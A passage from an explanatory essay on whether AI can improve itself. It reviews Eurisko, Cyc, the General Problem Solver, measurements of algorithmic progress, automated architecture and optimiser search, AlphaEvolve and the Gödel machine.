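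Lenat had also hoped that Eurisko would improve its own control code, the part that decides what to do next, but every attempt caused bugs. Eurisko had slightly more success with ordinary Lisp functions. Lisp has a fast test, EQ, for whether two things are the same object, and a slower one, EQUAL, for whether their contents match. Eurisko found that EQ could sometimes replace EQUAL and made that change in parts of its own code. This occasionally helped, but most of the replacements introduced bugs.

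### The dispute over AM

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that AI researchers often build large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which gives others little to build on. They used AM as an example, finding its methods obscure despite its impressive performance.

Lenat agreed with much of this and admitted to some sloppiness. His thesis lists 242 separate heuristics, for instance, but he had merged many of them in the code, which by his count contained about 150. Even Haase, who studied AM closely, gives a different account of how it found primes, in which AM found that some factorizations were pairs and then searched for the numbers that led to such pairs. Both routes lead to the same numbers, but the accounts differ on which heuristic led AM to them.

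Lenat had by then changed his explanation of why AM worked. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983), he and John Seely Brown attributed its success largely to the close fit between Lisp and mathematics. AM defined each concept with a short piece of Lisp code that tested whether something was an example of it. The test for a set of sets checks that an object is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives the test for a list of lists, another sensible concept. AM was in effect making small changes to small programs, and many small Lisp programs happen to describe useful mathematics.

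This explanation makes AM's early success look partly like luck. It also gives a second reason why AM stalled. AM's definitions eventually grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and simple changes to code that long rarely produced anything useful. The same thing had happened with Eurisko's first heuristics.

Haase (1986), in *Discovery Systems*, thought the explanation was correct but incomplete. He calculated that multiplication was only one step from AM's starting concepts and divisors five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found them. In his view, AM's more important achievement was forming intermediate concepts, such as numbers, that made some of these possibilities stand out. He concluded that a discovery program can keep going only if it can use its new concepts in the same ways as its old ones, which CANONIZE failed to do.

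Haase built a program called Cyrano to test these ideas. A prototype closely modelled on Eurisko reproduced about half of AM's reported performance, so AM's results didn't depend entirely on Lenat's code. It's unclear whether the shortfall came from a problem with Cyrano or with the reports of AM's performance. Haase then redesigned Cyrano so it would represent "all lists with five elements" as a full concept instead of a row of five Ts. But in 1987 he wrote that Cyrano wasn't yet advanced enough to show how a program should choose among the many new concepts it could form.

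### What was missing?

Lenat himself concluded that programs like these lack knowledge. In *The Nature of Heuristics* (1980), he called the difficulty of getting knowledge into a program the main bottleneck in building expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983), he illustrated why knowledge matters when a program changes its own rules. Suppose a program has three rules that recommend lime for cleaning up three different acids, and the lime runs out. Lye also neutralises acid, so the program could replace "lime" with "lye" in every rule. This works for two of the acids, but with sulphuric acid, lime also forms a solid that people can remove, while lye forms a compound that stays dissolved. A program that knew the reason for each rule would change only the rules for the other two acids.

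Lenat next built Cyc, the hand-entered store of common-sense knowledge that Hanson and Yudkowsky later argued about. The lime example supports his view, but the Traveller fleets complicate it, since he thought knowing so little had helped Eurisko design them. Ignorance may help a program find loopholes in a game that a computer can simulate, but it is much less useful for editing a complicated program, where most changes cause bugs.

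Yudkowsky thinks that Eurisko really did modify itself, but that its lack of insight made the changes too shallow to keep the process going, like a nuclear reaction that dies out. The H12 episode fits this description, since Eurisko learned to avoid one kind of bad change but didn't become much better at finding good ones. Lenat and Yudkowsky both think that Eurisko didn't understand what it was changing. Lenat hoped to fix this by adding a great many facts, while Yudkowsky thinks the program also needed a better way of thinking. Modern programs that edit their own code use language models to propose changes, so they at least have much more knowledge of programming to draw on.

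Sceptics think people did too much of the work for Eurisko's record to show much about self-improvement. Lenat chose the starting concepts, helped redesign the slots and removed bad heuristics every morning. The last may have mattered most, because he says some of the errors he caught would have wasted enormous amounts of time before Eurisko corrected them. But human help doesn't explain everything. Nobody wanted H59, and it seems unlikely that Lenat, who had never played Traveller, would have thought of the 101-person crew.

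Lenat reports one comparison in which learned heuristics sped up a search. In a simulation of evolving animals, random mutations brought almost no progress, while heuristics that linked useful changes, such as thicker fur and a thicker layer of fat, brought rapid progress. The comparison doesn't show that better methods help a program find still better ones. Lenat could have tested this by giving one copy of Eurisko its 11 new mathematical heuristics and another copy only the original ones, then comparing how quickly each found more. He could also have measured his own contribution by repeating the 1,300 hours of fleet design without his morning visits.

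## What do general-purpose AI designs show about the value of new ideas?

After Eurisko, Lenat thought that programs mainly lacked knowledge. Other researchers put their hopes in a general method of reasoning or, later, of learning. Each approach has had at least one large test, which shows how much the central idea achieved and what else it needed.

### The General Problem Solver

In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon, who had written the Logic Theorist, began work on a program for solving problems of any kind. Their General Problem Solver (GPS) kept its reasoning method separate from its information about each problem. In this method, called means-ends analysis, GPS compared the current situation with the goal, picked the most important difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If something blocked that action, removing the obstacle became a new goal, and GPS applied the same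 method to it.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how this works. Three discs sit on peg A, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move them all to peg C. Only the top disc on a peg can move, and no disc may rest on a smaller one. The most important difference from the goal is that the largest disc is on A instead of C. The middle disc is in its way and has to go to B, but the smallest disc is on top of it. The program therefore moves the smallest disc to C and the middle one to B. Now the smallest disc blocks C, so the program moves it to B as well and then moves the largest disc to C. The same reasoning gets the other two discs to C in three more moves, for a total of seven, the fewest possible.

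By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had applied GPS to eleven kinds of problem, including integration in calculus. For each one, people had to describe the objects and the permitted actions, rank the possible differences, and work out which actions affected which differences. Doing this often solved much of the problem. For example, anyone who realises that the largest disc matters most has nearly solved the Tower of Hanoi. GPS also learned nothing from one problem that would help with the next.

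Longer problems were the other difficulty. If there are ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps. If means-ends analysis rules out all but three actions at each step, about 3.5 billion sequences remain, which a modern computer can search. But for a problem that takes 40 steps, about 10¹⁹ remain.

### Cyc

Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. His staff wrote down common-sense knowledge in a formal language, concentrating on facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them. One was that people stop buying things after they die. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take at least 250,000 rules. He expected that after about ten years Cyc would know enough to learn most of the rest by reading.

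After forty years, Cyc had about 30 million rules and had taken about 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million, according to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project. It never became able to learn mainly by reading. It had some customers, such as the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to help medical researchers search patient records. But Lenat's company published little that would let outsiders judge Cyc's general intelligence.

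The work kept growing partly because common-sense rules have so many exceptions. Some also contradict each other, such as "Dracula is a vampire" and "vampires don't exist." Lenat's team handled this by dividing the rules into separate contexts. General-purpose logical reasoning was too slow with so many rules, so the programmers also added more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules. Cyc therefore needed new ideas about reasoning as well as more facts. One clear advantage of Cyc, which Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus stressed in 2023, is that a person can trace its conclusions back to particular rules.

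### Language models

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text, so its developers don't enter facts one at a time. A network that predicts text about wills and funerals well has to learn something like "dead people don't buy things." OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

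Developers have since greatly increased both data and compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, from billions of data points to trillions. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

Language models partly support both sides of the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky over whether a mind's power comes mainly from its content or its design. Hanson was right that a capable system would need an enormous amount of content and would have to get most of it from others. He also expected rivals to copy a good design. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability and found the ten best within about 0.2 units of one another. The top score was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the tenth-best model was only about four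 months behind the best.

Yudkowsky was right that a general method could replace much of the slow work of accumulating knowledge. A programmer can write the code to train a small language model in a few hundred lines, and the same basic method works for chemistry, cooking and French. Models trained this way learned far more in months than Cyc's staff could enter in decades. But the method didn't give any one project a lasting lead, and it needed huge amounts of computing power, a factor that a dispute over design and content leaves out.

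### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that could use more computation had far outperformed methods that relied on human knowledge. Many chess researchers, for example, had tried to capture how strong players think, but Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mainly on searching an enormous number of positions. Sutton described the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building in knowledge usually helps at first, so researchers keep doing it, but the gains level off while computers keep getting cheaper.

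This fits Cyc well, but it fits GPS less well. GPS used a general search method, yet more computing power helped it little when each further step multiplied the number of possibilities. A method also has to improve its results at a reasonable rate as computation increases, and someone has to find a method that does.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a similar objection within a week, in "A Better Lesson". He pointed out that the networks behind recent progress in vision owed a lot to human designers, who had built in the fact that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Deep Blue also relied on human design, using thousands of hand-chosen features to judge chess positions. The objection is sound, but it doesn't refute Sutton, because he wanted researchers to look for better ways of searching and learning. His essay is mainly about which ideas last, and he says little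 about how many remain to be found or how much each is worth.

### How researchers measure the gains

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by collecting data on existing models rather than by retraining old designs. They then try to separate the effects of compute from those of everything else.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started with an equation for a model's prediction error, L:

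L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants estimated from the models. More weights or more data mean less error. To represent better methods, they let each weight and each piece of data count for a little more every year, and then calculated how fast these values had to rise to fit the results. They found that the compute needed for a given error had halved every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold gain each year.

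Even so, compute accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance and methods for only 5 to 40 per cent, because compute grew much faster. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about newer models. The compute used for the top models in its data rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the gains from shared methods or companies' private know-how. Methods mattered much more for small models that matched the performance of earlier, larger ones.

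Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. The capability scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025 combines 38 benchmarks. They assume that

C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the benefit of more compute, and b represents the quality of its methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly saving in compute was e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

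The other is Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team at MIRI. Scher used a simpler method, tracking the least compute any model had needed to reach each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks. The weighted average of the trends was a gain of about 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. After considering other evidence, he settled on about 20-fold a year.

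Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and offers a rough guess of its own.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | The first, largest stage of training | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Catching up with earlier models | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
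| Epoch AI | All stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

### Why the estimates differ

They differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study leaves out the later stages of training, in which models learn to follow instructions or reason through a problem. Scher includes some of those gains, and he measures how quickly developers catch up with a capability that already exists. Catching up is easier than reaching a capability for the first time, partly because developers can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's ability with about 3 per cent of its training compute. Developers can't distil a model that doesn't exist yet, so catch-up rates probably overstate how fast better methods improve the best models, and that rate matters more for recursive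 self-improvement.

The data are also sparse. In their 2025 study, Ho and colleagues found that the first two Llama families imply yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and they couldn't explain the difference. Scher's trends range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score he chose. One of the steepest starts with xAI's Grok 3, but about a week after that model, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same score with an estimated tenth or so of the compute. Scher himself says that methods didn't improve tenfold in that week.

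The 2024 study has a different weakness. It assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If those with the most chips also have the best methods, it's hard to tell which of the two improved their models. Epoch AI reports an argument by economist Parker Whitfill that correcting for this might reduce the estimated rate of progress to as little as a ninth.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources that put the yearly gain at about three- or fourfold. Their agreement is probably a coincidence, because one measures the cost of running models and the other two measure the cost of training them. The evidence suggests that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, but it doesn't support a precise figure.

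### A few changes that matter more at scale

None of these estimates shows which ideas produced the gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by running ablation experiments, which remove or replace one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. They replaced individual components of a small modern transformer with older versions, such as an older rule for adjusting the weights or an older way of representing word order, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

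Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. If the separate savings multiplied together, a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the team's older baseline network, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient, so some improvements evidently overlap. Including published estimates for better data and other changes that the team didn't test brought the total gain to about 76-fold. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues had implied a gain of about 22,000-fold over roughly the same period.

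Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the gains depend on scale. Their baseline was an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer can compare all the words in a passage directly. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times less to reach a lower level.

A simplified example shows why the advantage grows. Suppose the old network's error falls in proportion to C⁻⁰·³ and the new one's in proportion to C⁻⁰·⁴, where C is compute, and the two are equal when C is 1. The new network can match the old one with only C⁰·⁷⁵ units of compute, so it is better by a factor of

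C / C⁰·⁷⁵ = C⁰·²⁵.

That is a tenfold saving with a budget of 10,000 units and a hundredfold saving with 100 million. A researcher who tested both networks with one unit would see no difference.

The other change that depended on scale was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any additional compute for a larger network. Two years later, DeepMind researchers showed with their Chinchilla model that network size and data should grow at about the same rate. The two rules give similar results for small models, but Kaplan's wastes more compute as models grow.

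The results of Gundlach and colleagues imply a total gain of 3,360-fold when extended to the typical training compute of notable models in 2023, which was far less than the largest models used. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7, and all the other changes together only about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two account for 88 per cent of the total.

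Measured algorithmic progress can therefore continue without new ideas. If developers keep training the same kind of transformer with more compute, its advantage over an LSTM keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one such series of models would appear to gain 63 per cent in efficiency each year when compared with an LSTM, but nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer.

The exact figures are uncertain. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, and small errors in the measured trends become large when extrapolated that far. Epoch AI cites a total of more than 20,000 from the same research, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites 6,930, both apparently from earlier versions. The LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they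 have on transformers.

Some evidence also suggests that steady improvement at a fixed scale can add up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms had cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, released in 2019, 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Training time isn't the same as the amount of calculation, however, because it also falls when code makes better use of the chips.

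### How much of it is data?

Some of the gains may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If methods improve tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier. Epoch AI finds that hard to believe, because the two models' designs aren't so different, and suspects that much of the improvement came from data. Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* objects to calling everything that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress".

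Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the effects of newer network designs and newer datasets. GPT-2's training data was mainly web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Recent datasets draw on far more of the web, and their makers train programs to predict which pages will improve a model. In their comparison, Patel and Han attribute most of the progress to data, but they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. Data's share is still uncertain, because Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier tests in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

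If data explains much of the progress, the content given to a system matters more than the success of a general learning method might suggest. Like Cyc's staff, today's developers spend their time deciding what a machine should know, but they do it by choosing, filtering and generating trillions of tokens of text, from which the network extracts the facts.

### Ideas that need large experiments

Ideas whose benefits grow with scale are hard to recognise early. A team with only small computers might reject a design that would be far better in a large model. Many other changes look good in small trials and then disappoint in large ones, according to Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by researchers at the University of Chicago, who found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and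 confirm.

A human or AI researcher who thinks faster would still have to wait for those experiments, so the overall gain would be limited, as in the 100-day project where only the coding got faster. More chips would allow more experiments at once, but the compute available for experiments is also limited.

Better judgement could reduce some of the waiting. The transformer's advantage was visible even in small experiments, and a researcher who tested several sizes could have noticed that it grew with model size. Kaplan and his colleagues also used trends across many models, but the rule they arrived at was mistaken, and later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of some of those models.

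## Can automated search find better architectures and training methods?

People designed the transformer and worked out the Chinchilla rule, but a program can also look for better designs by trying many of them. It needs a search space (the set of designs it can consider), a way to propose candidates from that space, a score for each candidate, and a rule for selecting which candidates influence later proposals. The score usually comes from training a small network and testing it on data it hasn't seen.

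Automated search can rarely try every possible design. If a design involves ten decisions with four options each, there are about a million designs, and training each one for an hour would take a single chip about 120 years. The search therefore depends on a good method for proposing designs, tests that need little compute, and a well-chosen range of designs to search.

### A network that designs networks

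*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used one neural network, the controller, to design others. Its main test was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For each layer, the controller chose the number of filters and their height and width. Filters are small windows that scan the image for patterns. With four options for each choice, a layer has 64 possible forms and a 15-layer network has about 10²⁷, not counting the different ways to connect the layers.

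A program built and trained each network the controller described, then rewarded the controller based on the network's accuracy. If a design did better than the recent average, the training rule made the controller more likely to repeat the choices behind it. The search covered 12,800 designs, with 800 networks training at a time on 800 graphics chips (GPUs). It took two weeks, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023). That is about 11,000 GPU-days.

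The best network misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test images, compared with 3.74 per cent for a similar human design and 3.46 per cent for another human design, which used a type of filter that Zoph and Le had left out. Zoph and Le contributed to the 3.65 per cent result by adding 40 filters to every layer of the controller's design, which had an error rate of 4.47 per cent on its own. In another experiment, they let the controller decide how far each filter moves between readings. This made the search space larger, and the best design it found was slightly worse.

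The controller also designed a component for networks that process text. A network using this component achieved a perplexity of 62.4 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

### How much did the search contribute?

Zoph and Le found that their controller did better than choosing designs at random from the same space. But Li and Talwalkar argued in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) that researchers had generally not tested random search fairly. The papers behind two leading methods had compared them with only a few random designs on the Penn Treebank: one for ENAS and eight for DARTS.

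Li and Talwalkar tried more than 300 network designs with the same amount of computing as DARTS. They gave each design a short training run, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated the process. In another version, the designs shared the weights of one large network, so they could compare 2,000 designs without training each from scratch.

| Method | Perplexity on the Penn Treebank |
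|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's controller | 64.0 |
| Random search, short runs first | 56.4 |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 |
| DARTS | 55.7 |
| Random search, shared weights | 55.5 |
| LSTM with a human-designed output layer | 54.4 |

The differences among the middle four are small. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their best search with different random numbers, they got 56.5 instead of 55.5, a larger change than the gap between DARTS and the simplest random search. They also checked 12 leading-conference papers on new search methods, and none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

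Random choice does well when most of the available designs are good. In these tests, people had done much of the designing before the search began, by choosing the operations, how the parts could connect, and how to train the result. A better search method still helped a little, but the best model in the table was an LSTM (a type of network from the 1990s) with an improvement that people had devised.

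### Evolving a training method

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes a search with far fewer human choices built in. The search started with empty programs and basic mathematical operations, changed the programs at random, tested them, and kept copying the better ones. It produced small neural networks that learned by gradient descent, the standard method of changing each weight in the direction that reduces the error. When the search started from an existing algorithm and the task required faster learning, it arrived at the technique of making large weight changes at first and gradually smaller ones later. The tasks were very simple and the techniques were already known, but the experiment showed that random changes and selection could rediscover them.

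Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to find something new. They searched for an optimiser, the rule that decides how much to change each weight. An optimiser works from the gradient g, which shows how the error would change if the weight w increased slightly. The search started from AdamW, a version of the popular optimiser Adam. In simplified form, AdamW makes these changes at each step:

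m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

w ← w − η(m/√v + λw)

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, η sets the size of the step, and λ pulls the weights slightly towards zero. The search led to an optimiser called Lion:

u ← sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

w ← w − η(u + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

The sign function turns any positive number into 1 and any negative number into −1. Apart from the pull towards zero, Lion therefore changes every weight by the same amount. Suppose the recent gradients for a weight have varied a lot, so that m is 1 and √v is 10. Adam changes the weight by a tenth of η, while Lion changes it by the full η, which is why Lion needs a smaller η. Lion also stores one running average per weight instead of two, which reduced the number of chips needed to train one image model from 16 to eight.

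Chen and colleagues kept a population of 1,000 programs. At each step, the search picked two at random, made a copy of the better one with a line inserted, deleted or changed, and removed the oldest program. The search took about 3,000 chip-days. They also tried more than two million random programs, and the best was much worse than AdamW. In such a large space, where nearly every program is useless, the search method matters far more than it did in Li and Talwalkar's experiments.

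The small tests, which took up to 20 minutes on one chip, were often misleading. In many runs, the programs kept improving on these tests while getting worse on a task about 500 times larger. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the promising programs on tasks ten and then a hundred times larger than the originals. They also simplified the winning program, which contained an unnecessary arcsine and hyperbolic cosine and calculated the sign of m as m/√(m²).

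Lion did well on images, sometimes matching AdamW's results with a fifth of the compute. It also trained small language models up to twice as fast. But on models with 1.1 billion to 7.5 billion weights, it gave the same perplexity as Adafactor, a human-designed optimiser, though Lion's models did slightly better on later tasks. Lion's abrupt sign function can also prevent some models from settling on a good solution, according to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025). Google has used Lion to train a model that predicts ad clicks, but Lion hasn't replaced Adam as the usual choice for language models.

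The idea of basing updates on the sign wasn't entirely new, since the optimiser signSGD, proposed in 2018, already did this. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that another evolutionary search arrived at sign-based updates, which suggests that the idea is useful. However, that search tested optimisers on training runs of only 500 steps, so its results are weak evidence about long runs.

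### A learning rule from games

Google DeepMind's DiscoRL is a rule for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The rule is a neural network rather than a few lines of code. Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues described it in *Nature* in October 2025.

In temporal-difference learning, people chose both what the agent predicts (future rewards) and how it corrects those predictions. DiscoRL's agents also make predictions whose meaning no one specifies in advance. A separate meta-network takes in the agent's actions, predictions and rewards and sets targets for the agent to learn from. Training then adjusts the meta-network so that agents following its targets earn more reward. After many rounds, new agents can use the meta-network as their learning rule.

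Disco57, the version developed on 57 Atari games, scored higher on those games than any published human-designed rule. Its results on other games are more informative, because a rule may do well on the games it was developed on without being good in general. Disco57 also did better than existing methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games whose levels keep changing, and its score on NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, would have placed third in a 2021 competition. A version developed on 103 games and simulated environments did even better on some unfamiliar tests.

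This is stronger evidence of a useful general method than a small gain on CIFAR-10. But people still chose the environments, the structure of the meta-network and the kinds of information it received. The games also give frequent, clear scores, and an agent can play them millions of times. The *Nature* paper didn't test the rule for training language models.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Like FunSearch, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to propose changes to code. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an automatic evaluator. The system then picks a program from its database, along with some others that might provide ideas, and prompts a language model with their code and scores to improve the first program. It applies the model's edit, scores the result with the evaluator, and adds it to the database. It then repeats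 the process with another pick from the database.

Most of AlphaEvolve's proposals came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model. The larger Gemini 2.0 Pro made occasional proposals, which were usually better. To save compute, the evaluator can begin with easy tests and drop programs that do badly. It can use about 100 hours of computing to test a single promising program, so AlphaEvolve can work on problems that require training a model.

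Random changes to code usually break it, as Lenat found with Eurisko, whereas a language model can propose changes that are likely to work. AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of proposals, compared with FunSearch's millions. It also did better with better language models, while FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones. This could create a feedback loop in which a better Gemini improves AlphaEvolve, which then helps train the next Gemini.

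People still decide what counts as better. Google DeepMind's announcement of its system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the team could set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve on mathematics spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which rewards led to valid solutions. The method is not hard to copy. An open-source system described in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

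### Why a 23 per cent gain became 1 per cent

AlphaEvolve's best-known contribution to AI training was a faster kernel, a small program that performs one kind of calculation on a chip. The kernel multiplied large matrices by dividing them into smaller pieces, and AlphaEvolve found better ways to divide them. The new version was 23 per cent faster on average than the one based on experts' rules, according to *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*. Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent.

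The rest of the training took as long as before. If the kernel accounts for a share f of the training time and becomes s times as fast, then

new time / old time = 1 − f + f/s.

With s equal to 1.23 and a new time of 0.99, f is about 0.05, so the kernel took up about 5 per cent of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. A second 23 per cent speed-up of the same kernel would save about 0.8 per cent, because the kernel would by then take up a smaller share of the total.

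Genewein and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain from better methods. At that rate, a 1 per cent saving in training time equals a little over three days of ordinary progress, and it would take 69 such savings, each on top of the last, to halve the training time. The saving still matters financially because a large training run is expensive. AlphaEvolve also reduced the time engineers needed to improve a kernel from weeks to days, which could matter more if engineers' time limits research.

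AlphaEvolve also made an implementation of FlashAttention, an efficient way to compute the transformer's comparisons between words, up to 32.5 per cent faster. It simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips and found a new rule for scheduling jobs, which recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Each change improved a heavily used component that people had already optimised, and the evaluator could test the changes precisely.

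Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year later, reports that the company regularly uses the system to help design its next generation of AI chips. It also reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers. If that figure is accurate, the gain was far larger than Gemini's, perhaps because Google's engineers had left much less to improve in Gemini. Neither company has published enough detail for outsiders to check these claims.

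### Agents that run experiments

Researchers have also used language models to search for new architectures. In July 2025, Yixiu Liu, Pengfei Liu and colleagues described a system called ASI-Arch in "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery". Its language models proposed designs, wrote the code, and analysed the results, drawing on earlier trials and a collection of human-written papers. The system ran 1,773 experiments using about 20,000 GPU-hours, and the paper reported 106 designs that beat the human-designed baselines.

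All of these were forms of linear attention, which takes less computation than the transformer's usual way of comparing words. The search used models with about 20 million weights, and the researchers then tested promising designs at about 340 million, still far smaller than a frontier model. Many researchers thought the title was overblown, and the evidence supports them. The gains over the baselines were modest, and when a search tests many candidates, some will score well by luck. For example, if 1,773 designs were equally good but their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of half a point, the best would appear about 1.7 points above average. Retesting the finalists on larger models removes some of this luck, but not all.

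The paper also claims a "scaling law for scientific discovery", because the number of successful designs rose steadily with computing time. A search that succeeded at a constant rate would produce the same pattern. The result doesn't show that each discovery made the next one easier or that the designs kept getting better at the same rate.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler project called autoresearch. A coding agent edits the training program for a small language model, then trains the model for five minutes. If the prediction error falls, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old version and tries something else. Because each run is so short, the agent can do about 100 experiments overnight. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions Karpathy's work as an early example of AI running experiments to improve AI systems.

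Karpathy reported that in about two days the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Those changes also worked on a model with twice as many layers, where together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. At the 2.5-fold yearly rate of progress that Cunningham and colleagues reported for this task, a cut of that size would take about six weeks. But the agent might not find another 11 per cent every two days, because several of the changes corrected settings that Karpathy had overlooked, and a program has a limited number of those.

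### Do the discoveries work in larger models?

Some designs that automated search finds on small tasks also work in larger systems. Zoph and Le put the text-processing component they found into Google's translation system, and it slightly improved the translations without any other tuning. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), a survey, architectures found on the CIFAR-10 image dataset also did well on the much larger ImageNet. Kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations, are especially likely to carry over, because engineers can test them on the same calculations that the large model performs.

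Changes to what a model learns are less reliable, as Lion's results on language models suggest. A search that relies on small tests can also reject designs like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. The search could test each design at several sizes, but this would take more compute.

At least one widely used family of architectures, Google's EfficientNet models for image recognition, published in 2019, came from automated search. The search found the smallest network in the family, and the researchers then made larger versions using a rule they designed themselves for increasing depth, width and input image size together.

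Nothing comparable has happened with language models, as far as public information shows. People designed the transformer, and search has contributed only parts of its later versions. In 2017 Prajit Ramachandran, Zoph and Le used automated search to look for better activation functions, which a network applies to its units' outputs. The best they found was Swish, which turns x into x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Many language models, including Meta's Llama, now use it in a component called SwiGLU. But other researchers had already proposed the same function under a different name, and Noam Shazeer, rather than a search, combined it with the rest of SwiGLU.

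## Can a program improve itself by rewriting its own code?

AlphaEvolve and similar systems improve other programs but leave their own search procedures, which people wrote, unchanged. A program that could also rewrite its own procedure might get better at finding improvements, though Eurisko managed this only slightly. Researchers have since explored two ways for such a program to decide which changes to keep. It can prove in advance that a change will help, or it can try it and measure the result.

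### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (2003), by Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part of the program deals with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, and another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, whatever the designers know about its surroundings, and the rewards it should collect.

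The utility u of the machine's situation at time t is the total reward it can expect from then until the end of its life at time T:

u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)].

The machine looks for a new program p′ to replace its present program p, together with a proof that

u(switch to p′ now) > u(keep p for now).

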